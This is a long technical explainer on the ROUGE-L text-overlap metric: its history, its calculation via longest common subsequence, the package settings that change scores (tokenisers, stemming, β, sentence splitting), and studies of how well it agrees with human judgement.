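# ROUGE-L as a Stand-in for Text Quality and SQL Correctness, and Where It Misleads

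## What ROUGE-L is and why it stands in for human judgement

ROUGE-L scores machine-generated text by how much of its wording appears, in the same order, in a reference text written by a person. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced it as a cheap substitute for human grading of automatic summaries. It is now one of the standard measures in natural language generation (NLG), the branch of computing concerned with software that writes. Researchers also apply it to answers to questions, large mixed collections of language tasks and sometimes database queries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply it by 100.

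### Candidate, reference and overlap

The general method is reference-based evaluation. An evaluator starts with a reference, a text (usually by a person) that counts as a good output. A system produces a candidate, and a program measures the overlap between the two. Take this pair:

- Reference: *The council closed the bridge on Monday.*
- Candidate: *The council closed the old bridge.*

The two sentences share five words in the same order, *the council closed the bridge*. Recall is the share of the reference's seven words that the candidate recovers, which is 5/7, or 0.71. Precision is the share of the candidate's six words that match the reference, which is 5/6, or 0.83. Leaving out *on Monday* lowers recall, and adding *old* lowers precision. F1 balances the two in a single score, here 0.77.

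Two related metrics are ROUGE-1, which counts the single words that the texts share in any order, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. The inserted *old* breaks the pair *the bridge* in ROUGE-2, whereas ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words. ROUGE-L still depends on word order. The nonsense sentence *The bridge closed the council on Monday* contains every word of the reference and scores 1.0 on ROUGE-1, but only 0.71 on ROUGE-L, because at most five of its seven words follow the reference's order.

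### An understudy for human judges

ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, "understudy" because it stands in for human judges. Lin, who worked at the University of Southern California, was addressing the effort needed to evaluate summaries by hand at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a summarisation contest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored. Even a simple manual evaluation there, with a few questions about language quality and one about content, would take over 3,000 hours. No research group could repeat that each time it changed its system.

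Machine translation researchers had already addressed the same problem with BLEU, a 2001 score that counts how many of a candidate translation's word sequences also occur in human translations. Lin and Eduard Hovy showed in 2003 that similar counts worked for summaries. Another team had proposed the longest shared word sequence as a measure for summaries in 2002, but had not shown how well it agreed with human readers. Lin tested this on three years of DUC results and found strong agreement for summaries of single documents and less consistent agreement for summaries of several documents.

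The human scores in that check measured only content. Judges went through a human-written summary unit by unit (a unit being a sentence or a clause-like piece of one) and estimated how much of each unit's content the candidate conveyed. The scores did not cover coherence, conciseness, grammaticality or readability, which Lin's introduction lists among the qualities that human judges of summaries traditionally assess.

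The DUC contest also shaped the measure. It counted only recall, which made sense because its summaries had target lengths, from about 10 to 400 words, so a system could gain little by writing at length. A chatbot with no length limit can raise its recall by writing more. Lin also allowed several references per document, because a document may have more than one good summary, and scored the candidate by its best match. Many later datasets have only one reference per document.

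### One number for 154 tasks

Summarisation researchers adopted ROUGE quickly. In *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of the field since 1990, Reiter (2026) reports that by 2010 the research community expected ROUGE in summarisation papers, much as it expected BLEU in translation papers. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that ROUGE was by then also used for video captioning and general text generation, and that ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L were the most common variants.

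ROUGE-L's use as an all-purpose score owes a good deal to one benchmark, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022). It contains 1,616 language tasks with written instructions and tests whether a model trained on some of them can do others it has not seen. Of the 154 test tasks, 119 are in English and 35 in other languages. Some have a short fixed answer, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and others call for free text, such as a title for a passage. Earlier teams had avoided scoring free text by testing only tasks with fixed answers and checking which option the model ranked highest. Wang and colleagues thought it more realistic for the model to write its own answer, so they needed a measure that works on both single words and paragraphs. They used ROUGE-L, which they call a "soft string overlap metric".

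The paper used ROUGE-L to rank models. On the English tasks, the paper's own model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0, against 52.1 for OpenAI's InstructGPT and 45.0 for GPT-3, which had no special training in following instructions. A model trained directly on examples of the test tasks scored 74.3, which serves as a rough upper bound.

They also tested ROUGE-L itself. For 60 of the English tasks, crowdworkers compared ten of each model's answers per task with the reference, and the model earned credit whenever the worker thought its answer was at least as good. Across the models, this human score and ROUGE-L had a Pearson correlation of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect straight line. On tasks with fixed labels, ROUGE-L and accuracy had a correlation of 0.970. Both correlations are high, but they compare averages. Each point in the human comparison is one model's mean over about 600 answers, so the correlation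 shows that ROUGE-L ranked several models of quite different strength much as people did, but it doesn't show whether any particular high-scoring answer is right.

Absolute ROUGE-L scores can also mislead. On the non-English tasks, a program that ignored the question and copied the answer from a random worked example scored 50.3, while InstructGPT scored 52.8. Many of those tasks have only a few possible labels, so a copied label is often right. Wang and colleagues call ROUGE-L a "good proxy" for overall performance but name rewriting and error correction as exceptions, because a model can score highly on them by returning the input unchanged.

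Later work on the same benchmark shows that average ROUGE-L scores can hide large differences between tasks. *Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports 46.0 overall for the largest Tk-Instruct model without examples in its prompt, but that average includes 81.8 on grammar correction and 19.1 on word analogies. The gap reflects the tasks at least as much as the model, since a corrected sentence shares most of its words with the faulty one. Kim and colleagues kept ROUGE-L as their main score and added two checks for the 58 tasks with fixed labels. One accepts near-equivalents, such as "Correct" where the reference has "True", even though the two share no words.

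Other papers relied on the original validation. *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023), for example, used ROUGE-L for every task and justified it by citing the 2022 human evaluation by Wang and colleagues. This is a fair argument for ranking models on the same benchmark, but it gets weaker with each change of task or type of model, and the 2022 evaluation included none of today's systems.

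### Still a main metric in 2026

Researchers still use ROUGE-L in place of human judgement. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, studies whether a model gives consistent answers when the wording of a question changes. Its main metric is ROUGE-L, measured on 11 test datasets that include commonsense reasoning and working out which sense of a word a sentence uses. Sadrieh argues that the usual alternative, ranking a list of options, gives the model candidate answers that a deployed system would not have. Ranking can also hide changes in what the model writes, and strong models soon reach its ceiling.

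Sadrieh then counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.375. Varying that threshold did not change which training methods came out best, so the comparison between methods looks reliable. The threshold is a loose test of single answers, though. If the reference were "not entailment", the opposite answer, "entailment", would pass with a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1.

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that predicts how well a language model will perform after further training, before that training is run. The tool predicts accuracy for multiple-choice questions, and for summarisation it predicts the ROUGE-L score rather than human judgement of the summaries.

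Surveys suggest these cases are ordinary. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) reviewed 113 studies and found that ROUGE was the most widely used metric, appearing in 74 of them. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers published from 2020 to 2025, and checked samples by hand. About 95% of the papers used an automatic metric, and ROUGE was still one of the two dominant ones in summarisation.

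ROUGE-L stands in for human judgement partly because it is cheap. Once the references exist, an ordinary computer can score thousands of outputs with no further human work. The same texts and settings give the same score every time, so another laboratory can recompute it. There is no trained model to choose, pay for or keep up to date. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, written at Google, describe word-overlap metrics as "simple, efficient, and language-agnostic" and as de-facto standards in the literature. Older datasets also encourage the use of overlap scores, since they typically come with one "gold" reference and an overlap score is the quickest way to use it. Yang and colleagues call the result "metric inertia".

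Researchers seem to choose automatic metrics out of inertia. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) reviewed 110 papers from 2023 and found 634 uses of automatic metrics. BLEU and ROUGE were by far the most common. The papers gave no reason for choosing the metric in 77% of the uses, and in another 10% they cited earlier work that had used the same metric. In five of the uses, the stated reason was that the metric agrees with human judgement.

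The main alternative is now the LLM judge, a large language model that grades outputs according to a prompt. Yang and colleagues found such judges in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when human evaluation had fallen to 43%. Overlap scores have mostly remained in use alongside them. This is understandable, since only 37% of the papers with an LLM judge compared its judgements with people's, and a fixed score that anyone can recompute has some advantages over an unchecked judge.

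Convenience doesn't answer the more fundamental objection that reference-based evaluation assumes the reference is the better text. Reiter points out that language models now sometimes write as well as people or better, in which case closeness to a human text is a poor measure of quality.

### Four things the score stands in for

ROUGE-L is a proxy metric, an easy-to-compute measure that people use in place of the thing they care about. A proxy is useful when someone has shown that it rises and falls with its target under conditions similar to those where it will be used. That requires naming the target, but Yang and colleagues found that, in a sample of 50 papers, authors named the quality being measured in only 21–36% of metric mentions. ROUGE-L has four possible targets, and evidence that it tracks one does not show that it tracks the others.

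Lin tested ROUGE against content coverage, which is how much of the reference's information the candidate conveys. The sentence about the bridge omits the day, so its recall falls, as it should in a measure of coverage.

Fluency is whether individual sentences are grammatical and read naturally, and coherence is whether they fit together into an ordered whole. Lin argued that crediting only matches in the right order captures sentence structure "in a natural way". This is partly true, since a candidate that closely matches a well-formed reference will tend to be well formed. But an ungrammatical insertion and a graceful one of the same length lower precision equally. Yang and colleagues nonetheless found that papers on dialogue and summarisation use ROUGE alongside human or LLM ratings of coherence and fluency more often than chance would predict, as part of a default set of measures.

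A high ROUGE-L score doesn't mean an answer is correct. The accurate sentence about the old bridge and the nonsensical one in which the bridge closes the council both have a recall of 0.71. Rudd and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a summary of the Apollo 11 mission that puts the landing on Mars but otherwise keeps the reference's phrases would score higher than an accurate summary that is worded differently.

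Programs use SQL to query databases, and a query is correct if it fetches the right data. Two queries that share few words can return identical results, while a query that matches the reference except for one wrong column name can return the wrong data.

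## Computing a ROUGE-L score and fixing the settings

ROUGE-L is calculated the same way for a summary, an answer or a database query. A program splits the reference and the candidate into words and finds their longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come in between. The LCS length divided by the reference length is recall, and divided by the candidate length is precision. Two people can get quite different scores for the same output if they split the text into words or sentences differently, or combine recall and precision differently.

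### Filling in the table

Lin illustrates the method with a four-word reference, *police killed the gunman*, and the candidates *police kill the gunman* and *the gunman kill police*. A reader can find the LCS by eye in texts this short. A program can't practically try every selection of words in longer texts, since a 100-word text has about 10³⁰ of them.

The usual method, dynamic programming, starts with the first words of each text and extends the answer one word at a time. Let L(i, j) be the LCS length for the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the candidate. If i or j is 0, L(i, j) is 0, because an empty text shares nothing. Every other value follows from its neighbours:

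- If word i of the reference is the same as word j of the candidate, L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1.
- If the two words differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1).

When the words differ, they can't form the last match together, so the program tries leaving out each one and keeps the better result. Here is the table for *police kill the gunman*, with the reference down the side:

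| | police | kill | the | gunman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| killed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| gunman | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom-right cell gives the LCS length for the two full sentences, which is three words (*police the gunman*). The program compares spellings, so *kill* does not match *killed*. Both sentences have four words, so the score is 3/4, or 0.75.

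The match is shorter for *the gunman kill police*:

| | the | gunman | kill | police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| killed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| gunman | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Here the LCS is *the gunman* and the score is 2/4, or 0.5. ROUGE-2 gives both candidates the same score, because each shares only the pair *the gunman* with the reference. Lin took the example as evidence that ROUGE-L works reliably on single sentences, since it gives the higher score to the candidate in which the police do the killing.

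### Recall, precision and the F-measure

Let L be the LCS length, m the number of words in the reference and n the number in the candidate. Lin defines three quantities:

- Recall: R = L / m
- Precision: P = L / n
- F-measure: F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

The weight β (beta) sets how much recall counts relative to precision. At β = 1 they count equally and F is F1. As β grows, F approaches recall.

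F1 has a simpler form. At β = 1 the top of the fraction is 2RP = 2L² / (mn), and the bottom is R + P = L(m + n) / (mn). Dividing one by the other leaves

F1 = 2 × L / (m + n)

The same substitution for any β gives F = (1 + β²) × L / (n + β² × m).

*RougeL*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library Keras, has an example for checking the identity. The reference is *the tiny little cat was found under the big funny bed* (11 words) and the candidate is *the cat was under the bed* (6 words). All six candidate words appear in the reference in order, so L is 6 and F1 should be 12/17. The page gives 0.7058824, which is 12/17 rounded to seven decimal places.

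The identity shows that F1 depends only on the lengths of the candidate, the reference and their longest common subsequence, so a wrong name lowers the score exactly as much as a wrong article. The candidate and reference lengths also limit the score, so a 6-word candidate can't score above 12/17 against an 11-word reference, however good it is. This limit matters when someone sets a pass mark.

### Broken matches and ROUGE-W

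Lin also scores the candidate *the gunman police killed*. It shares two pairs of adjacent words with the reference, *the gunman* and *police killed*, but in the opposite order, so the LCS can include only one pair. The LCS is therefore two words long and the ROUGE-L score is 0.5, the same as for the sentence in which the gunman kills the police. ROUGE-2 counts both pairs, so its score is higher for *the gunman police killed*, 0.67 against 0.33.

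ROUGE-L also doesn't penalize gaps between matching words. Lin shows this with letters in place of words. For the reference A B C D E F G, the candidate A B C D H I K has the first four letters in a row, while A H B K C I D has the same four in order, with other letters between them. Both score 4/7, or 0.571.

Lin designed ROUGE-W, a weighted variant, to reward the unbroken match. Each cell of its table also stores the length of the unbroken run that ends there. When a match extends a run from k words to k + 1, the cell's score increases by f(k + 1) − f(k) instead of 1, and a mismatch resets the run to 0. The function f must grow faster than linearly so that one long run scores more than several short ones. With f(k) = k², the run of four scores 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, while the four scattered letters score 1 each, or 4 in all. The program then divides by f(7) = 49 and takes the square root to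 undo the squaring. The unbroken candidate gets √(16/49) = 0.571 and the scattered one gets √(4/49) = 0.286.

This weighting can penalize a single wrong word too heavily. With f(k) = k², *police kill the gunman* scores √(5/16), or 0.56, because the wrong verb breaks its run. That is barely above the 0.5 for *the gunman kill police*. In his experiments Lin used f(k) = k^1.2, which grows more slowly and gives the two sentences 0.68 and 0.5. ROUGE-W still follows a single ordered match, so it also gives *the gunman police killed* 0.5. In Lin's test on 100-word summaries of single documents from 2001, with one reference each, ROUGE-W had a correlation of 0.85 with human scores, against 0.83 for ROUGE-L. The gain is small, and Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, which several other libraries build on, leaves ROUGE-W out.

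### Texts of several sentences

A summary usually has more than one sentence, and Lin gives a separate formula for that case. Summary-level ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and counts the reference words that match in any of these comparisons.

In Lin's example, the reference sentence is w1 w2 w3 w4 w5, and the candidate has two sentences, w1 w2 w6 w7 w8 and w1 w3 w8 w9 w5. The LCS of the reference with the first is w1 w2, and with the second it is w1 w3 w5. Together they cover w1, w2, w3 and w5, which is four of the five reference words, so recall is 0.8. The candidate has ten words, so precision is 0.4 and F1 is about 0.53. An older measure by Radev and colleagues used only the best-matching candidate sentence, which would give three matching words here.

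To score a whole summary, the program adds up these pooled matches over all reference sentences, then divides the sum by the total length of the reference for recall and of the candidate for precision. As written, the formula can count one candidate word several times. Suppose the reference is *The council closed the bridge. The council opened a road.* and the candidate is *The council met.* Each reference sentence matches *the council*, so the three-word candidate gets four matches and a precision of 1.33. Software therefore has to count each word at most as many times as it occurs in the candidate.

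Because the program searches the whole candidate for each reference sentence, rearranging the candidate's sentences doesn't change the summary-level score.

### Recall only, or F1

The recall-only scores of the DUC contests correspond to a very large β. Most software now reports F1, but some packages use other weights. The default β is 1.2 in PaddleNLP, Baidu's language-processing library, and in aac-metrics, a toolkit for scoring audio captions (*Source code for aac_metrics.functional.rouge_l*). Google Cloud's tutorial notebook *Evaluate Summarization* recalculates β for every pair of texts as precision divided by recall. Lin's paper gives this ratio only to explain what β means, and its examples use a fixed β.

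The tutorial's formula matches F1 whenever the two texts have equal lengths, so the four-word examples above don't reveal the difference. The Keras sentences about the cat do:

| Setting | Score for the same candidate |
|---|---|
| Recall only | 0.55 |
| β = precision / recall (Google Cloud) | 0.61 |
| β = 1.2 (aac-metrics, PaddleNLP) | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.71 |

On the 0–100 scale the spread is 16 points, and a paper could call any of the four "ROUGE-L".

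### One reference or several

When there are several references, Lin uses the candidate's best match, so adding references can raise a score but never lower it. A score with four references therefore isn't comparable with a score with one.

Lin's software then applies jackknifing, which leaves out one reference at a time, takes the best score among the rest, and averages the results. If a candidate scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 against three references, the plain maximum is 0.6. Leaving out the highest-scoring reference gives 0.5, and leaving out either of the others gives 0.6, so the jackknifed score is 0.57. This makes it fairer to compare systems with people. The references are often the only human summaries available, so each can be scored only against the others, and jackknifing scores the system against that same number of references.

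Another option is the mean over references, which would be 0.47 in this example. TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, the documentation of a widely used Python library, describes both settings, and its default is the best match. Galileo's *ROUGE Metric*, a guide by a company that sells evaluation software, summarizes a 2025 study by Casola and colleagues. They found that ROUGE needs 5 to 10 references to become as stable as BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning as represented by a language model instead of by spelling, is with one. They preferred the mean when there are many references, and found that the ranking of systems can change from one set of references to another. Small differences between systems may therefore not be reliable on the many datasets with a single reference.

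### Stemming and stopwords

Stemming removes word endings, so that *killed* and *kill* count as the same word. It raises the score of *police kill the gunman* from 0.75 to 1 and leaves *the gunman kill police* at 0.5. A change of tense does little harm to a summary, but it may make the answer to a grammar exercise wrong, so stemming suits some purposes better than others. The usual method, the Porter stemmer, applies rules for English suffixes and also merges some words with different meanings, such as *university* and *universe*.

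Porter stemming is optional in Google's package and off by default in Keras and TorchMetrics. Two packages that both use it may still produce different results. According to openEuler's *python-py-rouge*, which describes another Python version of ROUGE, the Porter stemmer in NLTK, a common language toolkit, differs slightly from the one in the original ROUGE script, so a few words get different stems.

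Lin tested stemming and the removal of stopwords, frequent words such as *the* and *of*, and concluded that removing stopwords usually improved agreement with human judges. This conclusion probably doesn't apply to ROUGE-L. In all 18 comparisons that Lin prints, the correlation for ROUGE-L is identical to two decimals for plain text, stemmed text and text without stopwords, but removing stopwords raised one ROUGE-1 correlation from 0.48 to 0.86. The most likely explanation is that the options had no effect on the ROUGE-L calculation in that version of the software.

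Google's package has no option to remove stopwords. The original list had about 600 words, including days and months, and Google gives the list's unclear licence as one reason for leaving it out. Using that list would remove *Monday* from the reference *The council closed the bridge on Monday*, so omitting the day would not lower a candidate's score.

### Sentence splitting

Google's package computes two versions of ROUGE-L. The rougeL version ignores line breaks and treats each text as a single sentence, while rougeLsum, the summary-level version, treats each line break as the end of a sentence. Many summarisation papers report the rougeLsum score as "ROUGE-L". Google's documentation gives the example of *Get To The Point*, a well-known paper on neural summarisation.

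If a summary has no line breaks, rougeLsum counts the whole text as one sentence and returns the same score as rougeL. To prevent this, the user has to add line breaks or turn on the package's sentence splitter.

Leaving out the line breaks between sentences can lower a ROUGE-L score substantially. Lightrun's *bart-large-cnn ROUGE-L scores*, a copy of a bug report, describes a user's attempt to reproduce the published scores of Facebook's BART model on a standard set of news articles. The published scores were 44.16 for ROUGE-1, 21.28 for ROUGE-2 and 40.90 for ROUGE-L, and the user got 44.05, 21.07 and 30.62. Only ROUGE-L fell much, by about ten points. The cause is probably sentence splitting, which barely affects the other two measures. When the whole text is treated as one sentence, ROUGE-L looks for a single ordered match from beginning to end, so a summary that makes the same points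 in a different order scores much lower.

### What the default tokeniser deletes

A tokeniser divides a text into words. The one in Google's package turns all letters into lower case, replaces every character that is not an unaccented Latin letter (a to z) or a digit with a space, and splits the text at the spaces. The forum thread *ROUGE score problem* quotes the pattern from the source file, "a-z0-9", and *rouge-score*, a developer's notes on the same code, quotes the programmer's comment describing the replacement. Many users get this tokeniser without choosing it, because Hugging Face's popular evaluation tools use Google's package to compute ROUGE.

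In English the effect is usually mild, since punctuation seldom carries the meaning. But *C++ is faster than C#* and *C# is faster than C++* both become *c is faster than c*, so each scores 1.0 against the other. The number −5 becomes 5, and 3.5 becomes two words, 3 and 5. The tokeniser also removes comparison signs such as > and <, which matters for database queries. In other European languages it breaks words at accented letters, so *naïve* becomes *na* and *ve* and counts as two words in the length.

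The package deletes text in other scripts entirely. In *ROUGE score problem*, a user compared two Arabic greetings that were identical except that the reference added the word for "my friend". All four words of the candidate appear in order in the five-word reference, so F1 should be 8/9, or 0.89. The package returned 0.0 because it had no text left to compare. The developer's notes record the same deletion for Japanese.

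This failure is harder to notice in text that mixes scripts, because the tokeniser keeps numbers and Latin names, so the score isn't always an obvious zero. For example, it reduces both 公司2025年利润增长 ("the company's profit rose in 2025") and 公司2025年利润下降 ("the company's profit fell in 2025") to *2025*, so ROUGE-L gives them a perfect score. Over a whole test set, most examples score 0 and a few score high because they share a number, so the average is just above zero. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns that Hugging Face's tool gives zero or near-zero scores for this reason unless the user supplies a tokeniser.

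Inserting spaces between Chinese words doesn't help, because the default tokeniser deletes the characters. One person in the forum thread suggested editing the installed file to accept Arabic letters too, but another tried this and still got zeros for Persian. A reply in another thread, *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*, mentions that Google's package now accepts a tokeniser from the user, which is a cleaner fix. LangCheck, a library for testing language-model output, uses this option to plug in a Chinese tokeniser. The adaptation in *multilingual-rouge* splits text with a tool for each language and removes only punctuation. Ecosyste.ms' *ROUGE for Multilingual Summarization* describes replacing each foreign word with a number, which works with the original script because the script keeps numbers.

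The user still has to decide what counts as a word. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program can count single characters or try to identify words. With the reference 我喜欢北京 ("I like Beijing") and the candidate 我喜欢南京 ("I like Nanjing"), four of the five characters match, because the two city names share the character 京, and F1 is 0.8. If the program splits the sentences into words instead (我 "I", 喜欢 "like" and the city name), only two of the three match, and F1 is 0.67.

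Languages with many word endings raise a related problem. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) points out that overlap metrics depend on complete words. In Turkish, *evimizde* ("in our house") and *evlerimizde* ("in our houses") don't match at all as complete words. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* split words into frequent fragments using the tokeniser of mT5, a multilingual model. This gives partial credit in such cases, but the scores are comparable only with others that use the same fragments.

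### Averaging and confidence intervals

Software computes an F1 for each example and then averages. The two pairs in Keras' second example score 0.706 and 0.909, and the page shows their mean, 0.807. Adding up matches and lengths over both pairs first would give 22/28, or 0.786, which is lower because the longer, weaker pair counts for more. Both methods are valid, but they weight examples differently, and the gap grows when a test set mixes one-word answers with paragraphs.

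Averaging also explains why a user in the thread about tokenisers got an F1 lower than both precision and recall. For one pair of texts, F1 always lies between the two. But suppose one candidate has precision 1 and recall 0.2, and another has precision 0.2 and recall 1. Each has an F1 of 0.33, so the mean F1 is 0.33, while mean precision and mean recall are both 0.6. An F1 recalculated from a paper's average precision and recall can therefore differ from the F1 in the paper.

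A test set is a sample, so the average score on it is uncertain. Google's package estimates the uncertainty by bootstrap resampling. With 500 scored examples, it draws 500 at random, allowing repeats, and records their mean. It does this many times and reports the range that contains most of the means, typically 95%. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the range extends about 1.3 points either side of the average on the 0–100 scale, so two systems that differ by half a point may be equally good.

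When comparing two systems, it is better to resample the per-example differences between their scores, since some examples are hard for both. In either case, the interval covers only the choice of examples, not the effect of a different reference writer or package, which can be larger.

### How often papers get this wrong

Grusky's *Rogue Scores*, a paper from the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, audited ROUGE scoring in 2,834 papers and 831 collections of published code, according to Galileo. Among the papers that cited a ROUGE package, 76% cited one with scoring errors. Only 5% of papers listed their ROUGE settings.

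The 76% covers only papers that named their software, and an error in a package may change a particular score a little or not at all, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of published scores are badly wrong. The 5% is more damaging. A reader can correct for a known package with known settings, but most papers don't give enough information to tell whether the gap between scores of 41 and 43 comes from the systems or from different default settings. Grusky's findings are a strong reason to distrust small gaps between scores from different papers. Comparisons within one paper, where the same program scored every system, are much safer.

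Practice has probably improved only a little since then. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* reports its scores carefully, naming the tokeniser and giving standard errors from 500 bootstrap resamples. Software has also converged somewhat, as TorchMetrics aims to imitate Google's package and Hugging Face calls it directly. Google's latest release is still *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022), which helps comparability but leaves a tokeniser for unaccented English as the default. The packages with other values of β also remain in circulation. These are scattered cases, and it would take a repeat of Grusky's audit to show how common careful reporting has become.

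### What to report beside a score

One line can hold most of the necessary details, for example: "ROUGE-L F1 (rougeLsum, rouge-score 0.1.2, Porter stemming, default tokeniser, NLTK sentence splitter, one reference, mean of 1,000 examples)". A full description includes:

- the version of ROUGE-L, sentence-level or summary-level, and whether the number is recall, precision or an F-measure, with its β;
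- the package and its version number, with any changes to its code;
- the tokeniser, the language of the texts, and whether the program used stemming or removed stopwords;
- the method of splitting sentences, if the score is summary-level;
- the number of references per example, and whether the program took the best match, the mean or a jackknifed score;
- the number of test examples, the way of averaging and a confidence interval, with the number of resamples;
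- the average length of the candidates and of the references, and any limit on output length;
- a link to the candidates and references themselves, so that another person can score them again with different settings.

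## Checking how far ROUGE-L agrees with human readers

A repeatable ROUGE-L score is only useful if it agrees with readers' judgments. To test this, researchers ask people to rate a set of outputs, score the same outputs with ROUGE-L, and calculate the correlation between the ratings and the scores. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.

Papers report three kinds of correlation between ROUGE-L and human scores. Pearson's measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's does the same with ranks in place of scores, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the metric and the people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.72 means they agree on 86% of pairs, and a tau of 0 means they agree on half, as expected by chance.

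### Averages and single texts

A correlation also depends on what each data point represents. At the system level, the researcher averages each system's human ratings and ROUGE-L scores, so twelve systems give twelve points. At the instance level, each output is a separate point.

System-level correlations are usually higher than text-level ones because averaging cancels errors. Good paraphrases score too low and faulty near-copies score too high, but if each kind is equally common in every system's output, these errors hardly affect the ranking of systems. The score of any one text remains unreliable. Averaging doesn't help when the errors fall mostly on one system. A model that often paraphrases loses points on nearly every text, and a larger test set only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

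The spread of quality among the systems matters too. Suppose a whole group of systems has a correlation of r, and a researcher then looks only at the better ones, whose quality varies u times as much as the whole group's (u is a ratio of standard deviations, below 1). If the metric's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to

r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

With u = 0.3, a correlation of 0.83 falls to 0.41, while 0.99 falls only to 0.90. So a correlation in the low 0.8s across a dozen systems of very different quality can be consistent with a weak relation among the best two or three, which are usually the ones people are choosing between.

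### Lin's correlations from 2004

Lin used human scores for content coverage alone, from the DUC contests of 2001 to 2003. The judges compared each candidate with a single human summary, even where several existed. Lin then averaged the scores of each system and calculated correlations for 17 versions of ROUGE. The Pearson correlations for ROUGE-L were:

| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | One reference | Several references |
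|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| One document, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One document, about 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Agreement was strong on single documents and headlines, but those comparisons covered few systems. For the 2001 correlation of 0.83, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.95.

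ROUGE-L's correlations with human judgments are much weaker for summaries of several documents. By the critical values Lin prints, a correlation must exceed 0.532 with 14 systems, or 0.632 with 10, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The results with one reference for 2001 and 2002 both fall short. Lin suggested that about 30 judged summaries per system were too few for stable averages. That can only be part of the explanation, because ROUGE-2 reached 0.83 on the same 2002 data where ROUGE-L reached 0.62. ROUGE-L did better on longer summaries of several documents, with 0.81 and 0.88 at 200 words and 0.82 at 400.

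All of these are system-level figures, so they bear on the ranking of that period's summarisers and not on any single summary.

### Later attempts to check the metrics

*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) surveys how researchers have validated automatic metrics since BLEU. Researchers reported good agreement with people for nearly every metric, but they used different tasks, datasets, coefficients and kinds of raters, so their results can't be compared. Later studies often failed to find the same agreement. Studies also disagree about which version of ROUGE is best. A 2013 study of news summaries found ROUGE-4 the best and ROUGE-1 the worst, while a 2017 study on other data found ROUGE-1 the best. A 2021 study that resampled its data found wide confidence intervals around the correlations for summarisation metrics.

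Several studies in the survey confirm the effect of spread. Novikova and colleagues found in 2017 that word-overlap metrics could identify poor systems but were unreliable at separating medium outputs from good ones. In machine translation, Mathur and colleagues found in 2020 that correlations weakened among the top systems, and that BLEU did worse once they removed outlying systems. Peyrard reported in 2019 that the versions of ROUGE disagree more often on highly rated summaries.

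The choice of raters can also change the result. In a 2009 study of computer-written weather forecasts, most metrics agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Agreement with crowdworkers is therefore weak evidence that ROUGE-L would agree with, for example, doctors reading clinical notes.

### When the outputs are better than the references

Until about 2022, researchers distrusted small differences in ROUGE but treated gaps of roughly five points or more as a sign of a real difference in quality. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, showed that this rule failed once language models wrote summaries from an instruction alone. They compared GPT-3 with BRIO, a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a large set of news summaries, and T0, a model trained on many tasks, including those same summaries. For each of 100 recent CNN articles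 and 100 recent BBC articles, three readers chose the best and worst summary. The researchers also computed ROUGE-L on 500 older articles from each standard dataset, including XSum, which is built from BBC articles.

| System | Readers' best, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Readers' best, BBC | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

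On the BBC articles, ROUGE-L ranked the three systems in exactly the reverse of the readers' order, with BRIO scoring 20 points above GPT-3. The human ratings and the ROUGE-L scores come from different articles, but that is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. A more plausible cause is that BRIO and T0 had learned to imitate the references and GPT-3 had not. On Newsroom, a fourth dataset that T0 was not trained on, GPT-3 scored slightly above T0 (22.2 against 21.4).

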